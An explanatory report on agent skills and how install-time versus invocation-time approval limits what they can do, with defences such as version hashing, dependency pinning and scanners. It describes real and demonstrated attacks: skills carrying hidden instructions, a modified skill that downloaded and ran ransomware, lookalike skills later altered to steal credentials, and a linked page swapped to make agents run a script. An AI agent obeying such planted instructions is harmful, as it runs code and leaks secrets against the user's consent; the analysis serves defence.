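# Install-time versus invocation-time approval of agent skills

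## What is an agent skill, and when can a person approve it?

An agent skill is a folder of instructions, often with scripts, that an AI agent loads when a task seems to need it. The agent is a language model that works in a loop, reading files, running commands and calling online services until it has done what the user asked. A skill provides what the model's training did not, such as one company's invoice layout or a tested script for reading the fields of a PDF form.

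A person can decide whether an agent may use a skill once, when the skill is installed, or each time the agent invokes it. The person knows different things at those two moments, and approval authorises different things. Comparing them requires knowing what the skill's folder contains and when the agent reads it.

The AI company Anthropic introduced the format on 16 October 2025, in a post titled *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills*, and released it as an open standard on 18 December. In April 2026, Agent Skills' own *Client Showcase* listed 33 products that supported the standard, including Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot and Cursor. On 22 October 2026, Anthropic donated the format to an industry body that hosts shared standards for agents (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026).

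The supply of skills has also grown. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes community marketplaces that list hundreds of thousands of skills, and notes that the major ones require no security review before publication. The user's approval may therefore be the only check that many skills get.

### What the folder contains

Agent Skills' *Specification* requires only one file in a skill's folder, SKILL.md. This file starts with a short header of labelled values, which must include a name and a description, followed by instructions in ordinary prose. The folder may also hold scripts, reference documents, and assets such as templates.

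Here is a small invented example, loosely based on the PDF skill that Anthropic used to explain the format. The folder looks like this:

```
pdf-forms/
├── SKILL.md
├── scripts/
│   └── list_fields.py
└── references/
    └── filling.md
```

And this is its SKILL.md:

```
---
name: pdf-forms
description: Lists the fields of a PDF form and fills them in.
  Use when the user mentions a PDF form.
---

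# Working with PDF forms

1. Run `python scripts/list_fields.py <file>` to get the field names.
2. Ask the user for any value you do not have.
3. Before filling in the form, read `references/filling.md`.
4. Save the result as a new file next to the original.
```

The name can have up to 64 characters and must match the folder's name. The description can have up to 1,024 characters and should cover what the skill does and when to use it. Authors may add a licence, a note on the software the skill needs, and an experimental allowed-tools field, which lists tools that may run without the user's approval.

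The format puts no restrictions on the instructions below the header. Li and colleagues point out that no mechanism checks whether these instructions match the description. An author could add a fifth step to the example, telling the agent to upload every PDF in the folder to some web address, and the file would still be a valid skill with the same description.

### How an agent loads a skill

The host is the program that runs the agent, such as Claude Code or Codex CLI. It loads skills and carries out the agent's tool calls, which are structured requests to do things such as read a file or run a command. The model cannot do these things by itself, so the host can allow a call, block it, or let the user decide.

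Twenty complete skills would take up much of a model's context, which is the text it can process at one time. Hosts therefore load skills on demand, in three levels. The standard's maintainers call this progressive disclosure.

When a session starts, the host scans certain folders for skills and gives the model the name and description of each. These take up about 100 tokens per skill (a token is a word or a piece of one). In the example, the model would have the name and description of the pdf-forms skill at this stage, but not its four steps or its script.

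At the next level, activation, the skill's full instructions enter the context. The model usually triggers this by comparing the user's request with the descriptions it has seen. Li and colleagues write the choice as a function *r*(*q*, *m*), where *q* is the request and *m* is the skill's name and description. It equals 1 if the model finds the skill relevant and 0 otherwise. The request comes from the user, although Li and colleagues say the skill's author controls both inputs. The author does write *m*, and a broadly worded description will bring the skill into more tasks.

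The model can also fail to activate a skill when it should. In early experiments described by the Agentic AI Foundation, a working group found that models often ignored available skills and went straight to their tools. Telling the model to read the skill first helped, but less as the context grew. A person who installs a skill therefore cannot know when, or whether, the agent will activate it. In many hosts, users who want certainty can activate a skill themselves by typing its name as a command, which makes the host insert the instructions without leaving the choice to the model.

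The agent loads the remaining files only when the instructions call for them. In the example, it opens `filling.md` at step 3, and never opens it if the user only wanted a list of fields. Anthropic therefore describes the amount of material a skill can carry as effectively unbounded.

Unlike a reference file, a script can be used without the agent reading it. When the agent runs `list_fields.py`, the script's output enters the context, but its source code normally does not. The agent could read the script like any other text file, but skipping the source saves context. If the script prints twelve field names and also sends a copy of the form to a stranger's server, an agent that hasn't read the source sees only the field names.

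An invocation is one activation together with the actions that follow from it. It has a clear beginning but no clear end. Agent Skills' *adding skills support*, the standard's guide for host developers, recommends keeping a skill's instructions in place when the host shortens a long conversation, because an agent that loses them continues with no visible error. This is sensible, but it also means that instructions activated for one tax form may still affect the agent's work on a different document several hours later, if the session is still open.

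### What a skill can reach

A script in a skill folder runs with the same operating-system privileges that the host gives the agent's other commands, so the skill adds no new ones. On a personal computer, these are commonly the privileges of the user's own account.

Those rights are often broad. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026) describes an agent that reads and writes files, runs shell commands, drives a browser in which the user is already logged in, and connects to outside services under the user's identity. The agent has this access before anyone installs a skill, and the skill directs how the agent uses it. Anthropic compares writing a skill to writing an onboarding guide for a new employee. The comparison also holds for permissions, because the guide contains no keys and the employee follows it using keys they already have.

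The same SKILL.md can therefore be fairly harmless in one place and dangerous in another. Li and colleagues describe a skill that runs in a sandbox (a closed-off environment with limited access) through Anthropic's programming interface, but with full local rights under Claude Code, unless the user turns on the isolation that Claude Code now offers. A person who reads the folder learns what the agent is told to do, but would also need to know the host's settings to tell what the agent is able to do.

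Approving a skill differs from approving one of the plugins that OpenAI offered for ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024. A plugin's code ran on its provider's servers, the model could call only the operations listed in the plugin's manifest, and users turned plugins on for one conversation at a time. Approving a plugin therefore meant approving a limited set of operations, whereas the skill format sets no such limit.

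A skill's author cannot enforce a limit by writing it into the instructions. Soldani separates instructions, which are advisory, from permission rules, sandboxing and operating-system isolation, which the software enforces. For example, the model may not follow a line in SKILL.md telling the agent to stay inside the project folder, but a host rule that blocks access outside that folder applies either way.

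### Where a person can be asked

A host can ask the user for a decision at five points in a skill's lifecycle. Few users will see all five, because hosts differ in which ones they use.

1. *Installing the skill.* The user copies the folder into place or fetches it from a marketplace. Every file is there to be read, and for skills from less trusted sources Anthropic advises doing so, with particular attention to scripts, to code the skill depends on, and to instructions that send the agent to outside network addresses. The user does not yet know which tasks the skill will touch. The decision may also travel further than intended. Many hosts scan a shared location, `.agents/skills/`, so a skill installed there for one host becomes available to the others.

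2. *Trusting a project folder.* Software projects can carry their own skills, and a user who downloads a project gets those skills without having picked them. The standard's maintainers suggest that hosts load them only after the user has marked the folder as trusted. Mistral's coding agent, Vibe, works this way. According to Mistral's *Safety, approvals, and permissions*, its trust dialog lists the files it has found but does not analyse them, and the same yes lets in the project's tool permissions and other configuration along with its skills.

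3. *Starting a session.* Here a host can offer trust for a single run, or let the user choose how often it will ask during the session. Mistral offers both, and its modes range from asking before every tool call to asking before none.

4. *Activating the skill.* The host can ask before the full instructions enter the context. This is easiest if the model activates skills through a dedicated tool, because the host can attach a request for consent to that tool. In many hosts the model just opens SKILL.md with its ordinary file-reading tool. Activation then looks like any other file read, and a host that lets file reads through will ask nothing. When the user types the skill's name, the command is itself the decision.

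5. *Taking a step.* Once the skill is active, each tool call it leads to is another chance to ask. The user can typically allow the call once, and some hosts also accept a longer-lasting yes. Some calls never raise the question. The standard's maintainers recommend, for instance, that hosts let the agent read files inside skill folders freely, since otherwise every reference document would bring up a dialog.

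From here on, "install approval" means a person's single decision to make a skill available to the agent. The simplest example is installing a skill. Trusting a project folder also counts, even though the user may be thinking about the project and not its skills. Trust for a single run is a short-lived install approval. The consent gap is any difference between what people believe an install approval covers and what it lets the skill do.

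Invocation approval is any decision the host requests when the agent uses the skill, whether about activating it or about a step it leads to. Choosing a mode at the start of a session determines how many later approval requests reach the user, but it fits neither definition because it doesn't approve a skill or a step.

The term "invocation approval" covers two decisions, whether to activate a skill and whether to run a command the agent requests after activation. For example, a user asks the agent to fill in a tax form. The host prompts the user to approve activating pdf-forms, and the user agrees. This loads the skill's instructions into the context, but no script has run and no file has changed. The agent then requests `python scripts/list_fields.py tax.pdf`, and the host prompts the user again. The user can still refuse, in which case the agent would have the skill's instructions but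 could not run the script.

A user who approves the activation judges a set of instructions before anyone knows exactly which actions they will produce, while a user who approves the step judges one action on one named file. Either approval can allow more than it appears to. After activation, the skill's instructions also influence tool calls that the host runs without asking the user. For example, Vibe's default mode lets file edits run without confirmation, so in a host with that setting, approving the activation could be the user's last decision before the skill's instructions lead to a file edit.

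A confirmed step can contain a whole program. The host has the command line but may have little information about what the command does once it starts. Mistral warns of such a limit in Vibe, which normally prompts the user before a shell command reaches outside the working folder. The check covers only the paths written in the command and misses any path that a script builds as it runs. In the tax example, the user would see `list_fields.py` and `tax.pdf` but would be approving everything the script does.

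## What does one install approval authorise?

An install approval lets a skill's author instruct the agent, through the skill, to do anything the agent is able to do. The approval lasts through every later session until someone removes the skill. The host separately determines whether the agent must ask before acting, and the size of the consent gap in practice depends mostly on that.

### Declared actions and available actions

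Li and colleagues formalise the consent gap with two sets. *A* contains every action open to the agent, such as reading and writing files, calling network services and starting other programs. *D* contains the actions that the skill declares, meaning those its description mentions and those its optional header fields name. The standard does not require *D* to be complete, and it does not oblige a host to keep the skill within it. The gap is the difference between the sets:

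*A* \ *D*

This is every action that the agent can take and the skill's author did not mention.

Their example is a skill called pdf-processing. Its description mentions extracting text and tables from PDF files, but its instructions go further. They tell the agent to run a bundled script, write the results to an output folder, call a second script if the user wants files merged, and download any PDF that sits on the network. On a personal computer without a sandbox, the example works out like this:

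| Action | In the description | In the instructions | Open to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract text from a PDF | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Merge several PDFs | No | Yes | Yes |
| Download a PDF from the network | No | Yes | Yes |
| Read an unrelated file, such as a private key | No | No | Yes |

A person who approved this skill based on its description agreed to text extraction, but the skill also makes network requests. Nothing in it is malicious, and a user who gives the agent a web address for a PDF presumably wants the file downloaded.

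A careful approver knows more than *D*. Li and colleagues include in a person's consent whatever part of SKILL.md they read at the time. Someone who read the whole file would know about merging and downloading, but the last row would still apply because the instructions set no limit on what the agent can do.

That row is also much the same for every skill on a given host. A one-page style guide and a skill for managing servers both leave nearly all of *A* undeclared. The formal gap therefore measures how much an install approval could cover, but gives a user little help in deciding which skill to worry about.

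Li and colleagues attribute three properties to an install approval. It persists across sessions. It does not distinguish between actions, so the same approval covers reading a file and deleting one, whether or not the user could undo the result. It also remains valid when the skill's content changes, because it is tied to the skill's identity rather than the version the user saw.

An install approval can extend to sessions that a user would not expect. According to Anthropic's Claude Code documentation, *Extend Claude with skills*, scheduled sessions in its Cowork product load the skills the user has enabled for their account. An approval given on Monday can therefore apply to a session that starts on Thursday night with nobody watching.

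A skill's effects can outlast the skill. Many agents read standing guidance from files such as CLAUDE.md at the start of each session. Li and colleagues point out that if a skill leads the agent to add a line to such a file, the line will affect sessions in which the skill never activates. Deleting the skill's folder does not remove the line.

### Uses that come after the approval

An approver can't know at install time which tasks the model will use a skill for, because that depends on future requests and on how the model matches them to the skill's description.

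According to the description of pdf-processing, the agent should use the skill when working with PDFs or when the user mentions them. Suppose a user writes, "Tell Maria I'll send the PDF tomorrow." Because the request mentions a PDF, the model may load instructions for processing and downloading files when the task only requires a short message. This is probably harmless, but the person who installed the skill to extract tables never considered this use.

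A malicious author has reason to write a broad description. Li and colleagues compare tuning a description to the model with inflating marketplace ratings, since both make selection more likely. They cite research on tool selection in which models reliably chose tools whose descriptions were written for the model rather than for human readers.

Some hosts offer ways to narrow this. In Claude Code, a skill's author can limit automatic activation to tasks involving certain kinds of file, or allow only the user to activate the skill. Users can also make the second change in their own settings, except for skills that come in a plugin. Both controls limit when the skill's instructions load, but not what the agent can do once they have loaded.

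The same instructions can also lead to different actions in different tasks. The pdf-processing skill allows the agent to read any PDF in the current folder, which might hold product brochures one day and payslips the next. Anthropic gives a more open-ended example, a skill with a few lines of instructions for Claude to fix an issue on the code-hosting site GitHub. The user supplies only the issue number, so the agent's actions depend mainly on what the issue describes, and someone else may have written it months after the user installed the skill.

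Even a perfect reading of the folder would therefore leave the approver uncertain. According to Li and colleagues, inspecting a skill's contents does not reveal every behaviour the skill will produce across all possible requests.

A skill that never activates can still influence the agent, because its name and description enter the context of every session by default. An author could put instructions in the description, and installing the skill would be enough for them to reach the model. Li and colleagues note that a reviewer who studies the steps but skims the header neglects the more consequential part of the file.

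This risk is comparatively easy to check because the description takes only a minute to read, although the reader has to treat it as text the agent may obey rather than as a product blurb. In Claude Code, letting only the user invoke a skill also keeps its description out of the model's context.

### When the host still asks

Li and colleagues write that an agent will follow an activated skill's instructions without the user confirming each action. That is a fair criticism of the standard, which requires no such confirmation, but it isn't true of every host.

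Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes the product's earlier default, which required the user to approve every file write and shell command. Installing pdf-processing would not have changed that setting. When the agent read the skill's instructions and tried to run the extraction script, the host would still have prompted the user to approve the command.

A third set helps to separate the two questions. Let *Q* contain the actions about which the host still asks. After installation, the skill can direct the agent towards anything in *A*, but only the actions outside *Q* can run without another human decision. The undeclared actions that the user gets no chance to refuse are therefore:

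(*A* \ *D*) \ *Q*

If the host asks about every write and every command, the actions left open are mostly file reads. If it asks about nothing, *Q* is empty and every action in *A* \ *D* is open. Rules that block an action outright remove it from *A*. According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, Claude Code applies such rules in every mode, including the one that otherwise bypasses permission checks.

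Installation alone doesn't change *Q*, but a skill's author can shrink it by pre-approving tools. In Claude Code, the tools listed in the allowed-tools field run without a request during the turn that invokes the skill, and the pre-approval ends when the user sends the next message. The field doesn't restrict any tools, and those it omits remain available under the user's normal permission settings.

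A skill's pre-approval can remove few or many permission requests, depending on how the author writes it. In one example from Anthropic, a skill pre-approves only its own script for drawing a chart. Another example, which draws a map of a project's files, pre-approves every command that starts with `python3`. Such a command can contain or point to any Python program, so the rule covers much more than drawing a map. If a skill comes with a project, its pre-approval takes effect once the user trusts the project folder. Anthropic advises users to review project skills before trusting the folder, because a skill can give itself broad access to tools.

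Claude Code also lets skill authors embed shell commands in SKILL.md. When the skill activates, the host runs these commands and inserts their output into the text before the model reads it, so the model cannot check the commands before they run. Users and administrators can turn this feature off.

Automatic modes shrink *Q* for all skills at once. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that, by August 2026, users on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans had such a mode by default. Enterprise customers and those using Claude through cloud providers still had to opt in. In this mode, the host sends each tool call to a classifier, a model that decides whether to block it, instead of asking the user. The classifier targets actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* adds that the host first applies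 any rules the user has set for blocking an action or asking about it.

For people who use this mode without such rules, the install approval may be the only human decision before a skill's instructions take effect. The classifier protects them, but it assesses the damage an action could do, not whether the action fits what the user thought the skill was for. If pdf-processing led the agent to edit an unrelated document in the same project, the classifier might well allow it, since the user could reverse the edit and nothing would leave the environment.

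The gap is wider still when nobody is present, because the user could not answer an approval request even if the host made one. Soldani lists scheduled routines among the main places where risk concentrates, because a routine runs with every credential connected to the account and a classifier may approve its actions in place of a person.

### One approved command with hidden effects

Even if a host asks before every command, there can still be a large gap between what a user approves and what a skill does, because one command can start a script with many effects. Cherny (2025) demonstrated this in a controlled environment in *From Productivity Boost to Ransomware Nightmare*. Cherny works for Cato Networks, which sells network security.

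Cherny started with a public skill from Anthropic that makes animated images. He added a small helper that seemed to do finishing work on the saved image but actually downloaded another program from the internet and ran it. For the test, that program was real ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment to unlock them, and it encrypted the files in the test environment. The approval requests had shown code that looked safe, and no further request, warning or log entry appeared when the hidden program ran.

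Li and colleagues describe users who approved this skill with no reason to expect such effects, but Cherny's account describes a test and reports no real victims. Cherny says that users see approval prompts even in the strictest mode, so the demonstration does not prove that installing a skill removes them. It shows that a user can answer those prompts and still not know what they have allowed. *Q* included the command that started the script but not the download or the encryption, because the host treated everything the script did as part of the command.

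The accounts differ on what the agent saw. Li and colleagues say it had nothing to judge, because skills load without putting a script's source in the context. According to Axios' *Researchers trick Claude plug-in into deploying ransomware* (2025), Claude reviewed the visible code but could not see the code that the skill fetched later. Cherny's account fits this version better. If Axios' version is right, making agents read scripts before running them would not have been enough here.

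A person who read every file at installation could have noticed that an image tool downloads and runs external code, and refused it for that reason. They could not have inspected the downloaded program, because it was not in the folder.

Cato reported its findings to Anthropic on 30 October 2025. Anthropic replied that skills are meant to execute code and that users are responsible for choosing skills they trust. It also said that the host asks users before running a skill and warns them that Claude may use the skill's instructions, code or files. Cherny accepts that skills need to run code but objects to how far the initial trust extends. The warning Anthropic quotes is accurate for both the original image skill and the modified version, so it doesn't help users tell them apart.

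### What published skills are able to do

One altered skill doesn't show how often published skills have this kind of reach. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) examined 6,309 listings from two marketplaces, skillsmp (3,947) and ClawHub (2,362). The sample excludes the most popular skills, which already receive scrutiny, and those that nobody uses.

First, a language model read every file in each listed skill's folder and recorded which kinds of action the files gave evidence for. Then an agent ran the skill in a sandbox while the system recorded its tool calls, the programs it started and its network activity. A model from a different company usually assessed that record. All but three of the listings went through this second stage, whether or not the first had found anything suspicious. Earlier studies had run only the skills that already looked suspect, which would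 have missed harmless skills with a wide reach.

Metano Labs, where three of the five authors work, built and runs the scanner. No outside party has evaluated it, and the raw results are not public, so the percentages below are best read as one company's estimates. Those in the right-hand column are the study's counts divided by 6,309. The categories in the two columns match only roughly.

| Kind of action | Evidence in the files | Recorded in the sandbox run |
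|---|---|---|
| Running shell commands | about 50% | 8% |
| Reading files | 35% | no comparable count |
| Writing files | 31% | 41% |
| Contacting the network | 31% | 5% |
| Accessing credentials | 13% | 5% |

Seven in ten listings had at least one capability that the study classes as elevated. Unlike *A* \ *D*, the file evidence column differs from skill to skill. It estimates which of its existing powers a particular folder is likely to lead the agent to use.

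Most skills with this reach show no sign of bad intent. The scanner rated 338 listings (5.4%) suspicious or malicious. At the two highest levels of exposure, which measure how far a skill's capabilities extend, 1,306 listings had a benign verdict and 315 did not. The researchers also read 140 randomly chosen benign listings in full and found no missed threat. An approver who asks only whether a skill is malicious would therefore accept most of the skills with the widest reach.

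Some combinations of capabilities deserve more attention than any single capability. The study found 397 listings with evidence of both credential access and network access, which together create a possible route for passwords or keys to leave the computer. It did not find that all these skills used that route.

The sample was also not designed to represent either marketplace as a whole, and one publisher accounts for 266 of the listings. A model produced the capability labels as free text, and the researchers grouped them afterwards. They read 140 listings to test for missed malice, not to check whether the capability labels were right.

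### What a trial run can tell an approver

Half the listings had evidence that they could use a shell, but about one in twelve used one during its sandbox run. Pandey and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that a single session exercises only a small part of a skill. For instance, a skill may merge files only when asked, so a trial whose task is to make a table will never run the merging script.

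The explanation is sensible, but the one-in-twelve figure is doubtful. A few of the listings also had a control run, and shell use appeared in every control, so recorded shell use does not show that the skill caused it. Shell use was recorded for 518 listings. Reads of environment variables (settings that often hold passwords) were also recorded for exactly 518, and a second model analysed the files of exactly 518. This match, which the researchers do not comment on, may mean that the figure reflects how they processed one batch.

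Other counts suggest that the runs' figure for shell use could be too low. The runs recorded programming-language software in 1,448 listings and package installers in 1,105, and agents normally start such programs through a shell. The runs also showed file writing more often than the skills' files gave evidence for, and the agent running the tests may have written files regardless of the skill. The contrast between half and one in twelve is therefore poor evidence of how often skills use a shell.

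The researchers found a family of listings with a setup script that makes lasting changes to the agent's configuration. No other file in those skills mentions the script, so the sandbox runs never started it. An approver who tried one of these skills before installing it would probably have seen nothing wrong, but could have found the script by opening every file.

Trials catch some things that reading misses. In the study, 708 listings had risk findings from the trial alone, 1,653 from reading alone and 978 from both. Someone deciding whether to install a skill would do well to use both methods, and to treat a clean trial as evidence about the tasks they tried.

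A few clean trials are weak evidence that a skill is safe. Suppose a skill does something unwanted in a fraction *p* of tasks, and each trial is an independent, typical task. The chance that *n* trials all look clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 5%, ten trials will all look clean about 60% of the time, and it takes 59 to bring that chance below 5%. This calculation also assumes that the skill behaves the same way later as it does during a trial. In the Cato demonstration the harmful program came from the internet, so an author could serve a harmless one during the trials and replace it after the user had installed the skill.

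## Does an install approval still hold after a skill changes?

An install approval still holds by default after a skill changes, because it is tied to the skill's identity and not to its content. Skill packages are one instance of a pattern that *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) calls "checked once, trusted forever". A host verifies a package's signature at installation and relies on that result at every later invocation.

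After a user approves a skill, someone can edit the skill's own files, publish a new version of a software package that its scripts need (a dependency), or rewrite a web page that the skill tells the agent to consult. Only an edit to the skill's own files changes the folder that the user approved.

### What the reviewer could have seen

A person who reviews a skill's files sees them as they are that day. In July 2026, attackers took advantage of this on skills.sh, a public registry run by the cloud company Vercel. Zenity Labs, which discovered the attack, reports in *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* that the attackers copied a genuine tool's skills and published them under a similar name. The listings started to collect installs on 5 July, when the files were still identical to the originals. On 11 July the attackers added a setup document that led agents to run a program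 for stealing passwords and keys. That day the registry's trending list showed about 46,600 installs across six of the skills.

A careful reviewer on 5 July might have noticed that the publisher was not the tool's real maker, but would have found nothing harmful in the skill files. A week later, the setup document contained the harmful command, while the main files described only ordinary tasks. The agent opened the setup document only when the tool needed installing.

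A marketplace's own check can also become outdated when a skill changes. The company Orca Security submitted a harmless skill to a marketplace, waited for it to pass the security scan, and then added malicious instructions to the skill's repository.

The reviewer has less information when a dependency is replaced. SafeDep's *Agent Skills Threat Model* describes a skill that formats code with a short, harmless script. The script names a package it needs but no version, so the tool that runs the script downloads the latest one. The package is also harmless at the time of review, but its owner can later publish a malicious version, which new runs of the skill will use. SafeDep, which makes software for checking dependencies, did not publish such a version, so its example shows that the attack is possible, not that anyone has carried it out.

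The reviewer of that skill could have seen the package's name and noticed that no version number was given. With more effort, they could have read the package as it stood, but not the version its owner would publish next.

Dependencies without a fixed version are too common to be much of a warning. Pandey and colleagues studied 6,309 listings and found that 2,830 of the 2,871 that declared dependencies (99%) had at least one without a fixed version. Many developers presumably leave versions open for a good reason, to receive bug fixes.

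A change to a web page that a skill relies on is even harder to anticipate. Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, describes an experiment that Niv Hoffman and Or Nevo of the security firm AIR published on 22 June 2026. They built a skill for making landing pages with Stitch, a Google design tool. The skill instructed the agent to follow setup documentation at a web address that AIR controlled. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the address at first led to Google's real documentation, and every scanner AIR tried rated the skill safe. After people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with one that instructed the agent to download and run a script. The script only sent the user's email address to AIR.

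AIR says the skill reached roughly 26,000 agents. Nobody has confirmed that number, and the firm was about to launch its own skill marketplace. The method is better supported, because Hoppe examined the published skill file and found no malicious line in it. The file was still public that September.

The reviewer could have noticed that the address did not belong to Google. Opening it would not have helped, since it led to the right documentation. *Authoring Agent Skills* (2026) recommends checking every outside address against the skill's stated purpose. For this skill, the reviewer would have had to check who owned the address as well as what the page contained.

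Many skills depend on outside text in this way. Li and colleagues report that 17,822 of 142,836 scanned skills (about one in eight) relied on untrusted outside instructions that could change. Together those skills had 6.7 million installs. The security vendor PromptArmor reports a much higher share, 52.1% of 1,046,413 skills, but it counts any skill with an external package or web address. The lower figure is closer to the risk in AIR's experiment, where the agent took instructions from the page.

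### Approving one exact version

Version-bound approval covers only the content that the user reviewed, and lapses when that content changes. It relies on hashes. A hash is a short value computed from a file's bytes, and changing even one character of the file produces a different value. With the pdf-forms skill, it would work like this:

1. When the user approves the skill, the host computes a hash of each of its three files and saves the hashes with the files' names.
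2. Before it loads the skill again, the host computes the hashes afresh and compares them with the saved ones. It also checks for files that are new or missing.
3. If everything matches, the host loads the skill without asking.
4. If anything differs, the host holds the skill back, shows the user what changed and asks again. A user who refuses can carry on with the old version, provided the host kept a copy.

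The saved record might look like this, with invented and shortened hashes:

```
pdf-forms, approved 3 June
SKILL.md                  9f2c...
scripts/list_fields.py    41ab...
references/filling.md     c07e...
```

If the hash of `filling.md` has changed to `8d13...` a week later, the host can show the user just that file, and the user doesn't have to reread the other two.

The record has to cover the whole folder, because a host that hashed only SKILL.md could miss a harmful command in a reference document, which is where Zenity Labs found one. The record also needs protection. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) includes an example of such a record, a lockfile that contains a version number and a hash for each skill, plus a hash of the whole list to reveal tampering. However, anyone who can rewrite the list can also compute a new overall hash, so a host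 would do better to keep the record where the agent cannot write.

It also matters when the host checks for changes, because the agent reads a skill in stages. If the host compares hashes only when a session starts, someone could change a script after the check but before the agent runs it. The security company Snyk describes a host that watches its skill folders and reloads changed skills during a session, so an altered skill takes effect immediately.

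*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) proposes a stricter rule, under which a loaded skill stays unchanged until the session ends. If the agent tries to edit the skill, a person must approve or reject the edit, and a log records the decision with the hashes from before and after the edit. An approved edit creates a new skill, which needs verification before the next session.

Some existing tools approve a skill's source instead of its content. Intent, a tool from the open-source project TanStack, finds skills inside the JavaScript packages that a software project uses. The user lists the packages or individual skills to allow. TanStack's *Trust model* acknowledges that allowing a package also allows skills its author adds later, and that allowing one named skill still lets its instructions change. Intent does not yet track such changes or notify the user of them. It rejects skills directly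 from a Git repository until it can tie them to an exact revision and hash.

### Which measure catches which change

People propose hashing the skill's files, asking for approval again only when a change is large, and having authors pin dependencies, which means naming the exact version of each package that a script needs.

| Measure | Edited skill file | Replaced dependency | Rewritten outside page |
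|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of every file in the folder | Caught | Missed, unless the package is in the folder | Missed |
| Re-approval for large changes only | Caught if the change counts as large | Missed | Missed |
| Pinned dependencies | Missed | Prevented for pinned packages | Missed |

Pinning and hashing depend on each other. In SafeDep's example, a pinned version would have kept the script on the package the reviewer could inspect. But the pin is a line in the skill's own script, and the author could later change it to a malicious version. A hash of the script would detect that edit, so the host would prompt for approval again.

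Pins also have to cover every package's own dependencies. A version number guarantees the same code only if the registry never changes the files for that version, which is why some lockfiles also record a hash for each package. The drawback of pinning is that security fixes are no longer installed automatically.

A hash of the skill's files doesn't detect a change to a page the skill links to, because the page isn't one of the files. In its experiment, AIR replaced the page at the address in SKILL.md without needing to change the skill's text, so every hash would have matched.

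An author can close this route by saving a copy of the page in the skill's folder, where the hash covers it, though the copy will go out of date. The host could instead hash the page at approval and check it against that hash each time the agent fetches it. That would work for a page that rarely changes, but on many sites it would raise constant false alarms over changes such as a new date or a corrected typo.

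Asking for approval again only after large changes is unreliable, because the size of an edit is a poor guide to its effect. The example skill tells the agent to save the filled-in form as a new file next to the original. An edit of a few words could make the agent overwrite the original instead. Version numbers don't solve the problem, because the skill's author decides whether to call an update major or minor.

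*The Decomposition Is the Fingerprint* (2026) offers a more careful way to compare versions by giving each part of a skill, such as its instructions or code, a fingerprint that stays similar when the part changes slightly. A reviewer can use these fingerprints to find the approved version most similar to a new one. The paper states that a close match cannot certify that a part is unchanged. Exact hashes are still necessary to decide where the new review should start.

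That suggests a better compromise than a size threshold. The host asks about every change, but shows the user only the parts that differ.

### Is it worth asking at every update?

One argument against asking for approval so often is that skills may not change much. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* reports this argument from Noma Security, which compared skills with MCP servers (programs that supply tools to agents through a shared protocol). Many users set up an MCP server to run its latest version, so the computer may fetch new code each time the agent loads it. Skills are usually static files that someone has to update by hand, so Noma considers them harder to replace silently.

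Noma's argument is right about the copied files. Someone who installed one of the lookalike skills before 11 July and never updated it would have kept the clean skill files. But the argument doesn't cover SafeDep's example or AIR's experiment, because neither requires any change to the installed files.

Updating skills by hand also doesn't ensure that anyone reviews the changes. In the marketplace that Orca Security tested, the update command only updates all installed skills at once, and users cannot look at the changes first or stay on a chosen version. With a tool like Intent, a developer can bring in new instructions by updating a package for an unrelated reason.

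Version-bound approval would produce a modest number of requests for most people. A user with 20 skills that each change once a month would get 240 requests a year, or between four and five a week. A host that prompts for every shell command can exceed that in an afternoon. If skills change as rarely as Noma suggests, there would be fewer requests, and most would come just after the user had chosen to update something.

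Reading the changes is the greater burden. A user who can't read Python learns little from seeing which lines of a script changed, and may approve the update because the skill worked before. Teams can avoid some of this burden by having one competent person review each update for everyone.

Skills that agents rewrite are a harder case because they could change several times a day. *Harnessing Agent Skills* (2026) compares hosts that allow this. Hermes Agent can require approval before the agent changes a skill. OpenClaw checks a change as the agent writes it, keeps earlier versions and lets the user undo it. It does not require a review before the agent uses the new version, so somebody has to notice a bad change before it can be undone.

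For skills that people install from others, asking for approval again whenever the content changes seems worth the interruption, particularly if the skill includes scripts. These requests are few, and without them a version-bound approval would let an attacker's edit through.

### What scanners add

A host could further reduce requests by asking only about skills or updates that an automatic scanner flags. Scanners look for known signs of trouble, such as hidden instructions or code that sends passwords to another computer. They are fast and can read every file, which few users will do.

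They also raise many false alarms. Alfred and Bob (2026), in *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours*, describe how the company Workloft ran NVIDIA's SkillSpector scanner on 107 skills, plugins and sets of configuration files from its own agents, without the scanner's optional language model. The scanner reported 276 problems that it rated high or critical. The company read all of them and judged none to be malicious. Seven accurately described something in the files. The other 269 were false alarms, some of them caused by security instructions that quoted an attack in order to warn the agent about it.

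Workloft then planted ten malicious skills of its own. Set to block anything with a high or critical finding, the scanner stopped nine of them, but it would also have blocked 41 of the 107 harmless items. The scanner's default verdict is more lenient and would have let four of the ten malicious skills through.

If 10 in every 1,000 skills were malicious and the scanner performed as it did at Workloft, it would block 9 of those 10 and about 379 of the 990 harmless ones. Only about one blocked skill in 43 would be malicious. Someone would still have to check each one, and could easily get used to finding nothing. The scanner's rates come from a single small test with attacks that the testers wrote themselves, so they may not apply elsewhere.

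Scanners also miss what the original reviewer missed. The ones AIR tested examined only the files in the package, not the page behind the link. The Hacker News reports that another security firm, Trail of Bits, had bypassed several of the same scanners three weeks earlier. An attacker can keep adjusting a skill until it passes, while each scan checks only one fixed version. Rescanning after each update would catch some edited files but would still miss a rewritten page.

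### Withdrawing an approval

People who approved a skill need a way to revoke that approval if the skill is found to be malicious. A marketplace can remove the listing, but this does not delete copies that users have already installed.

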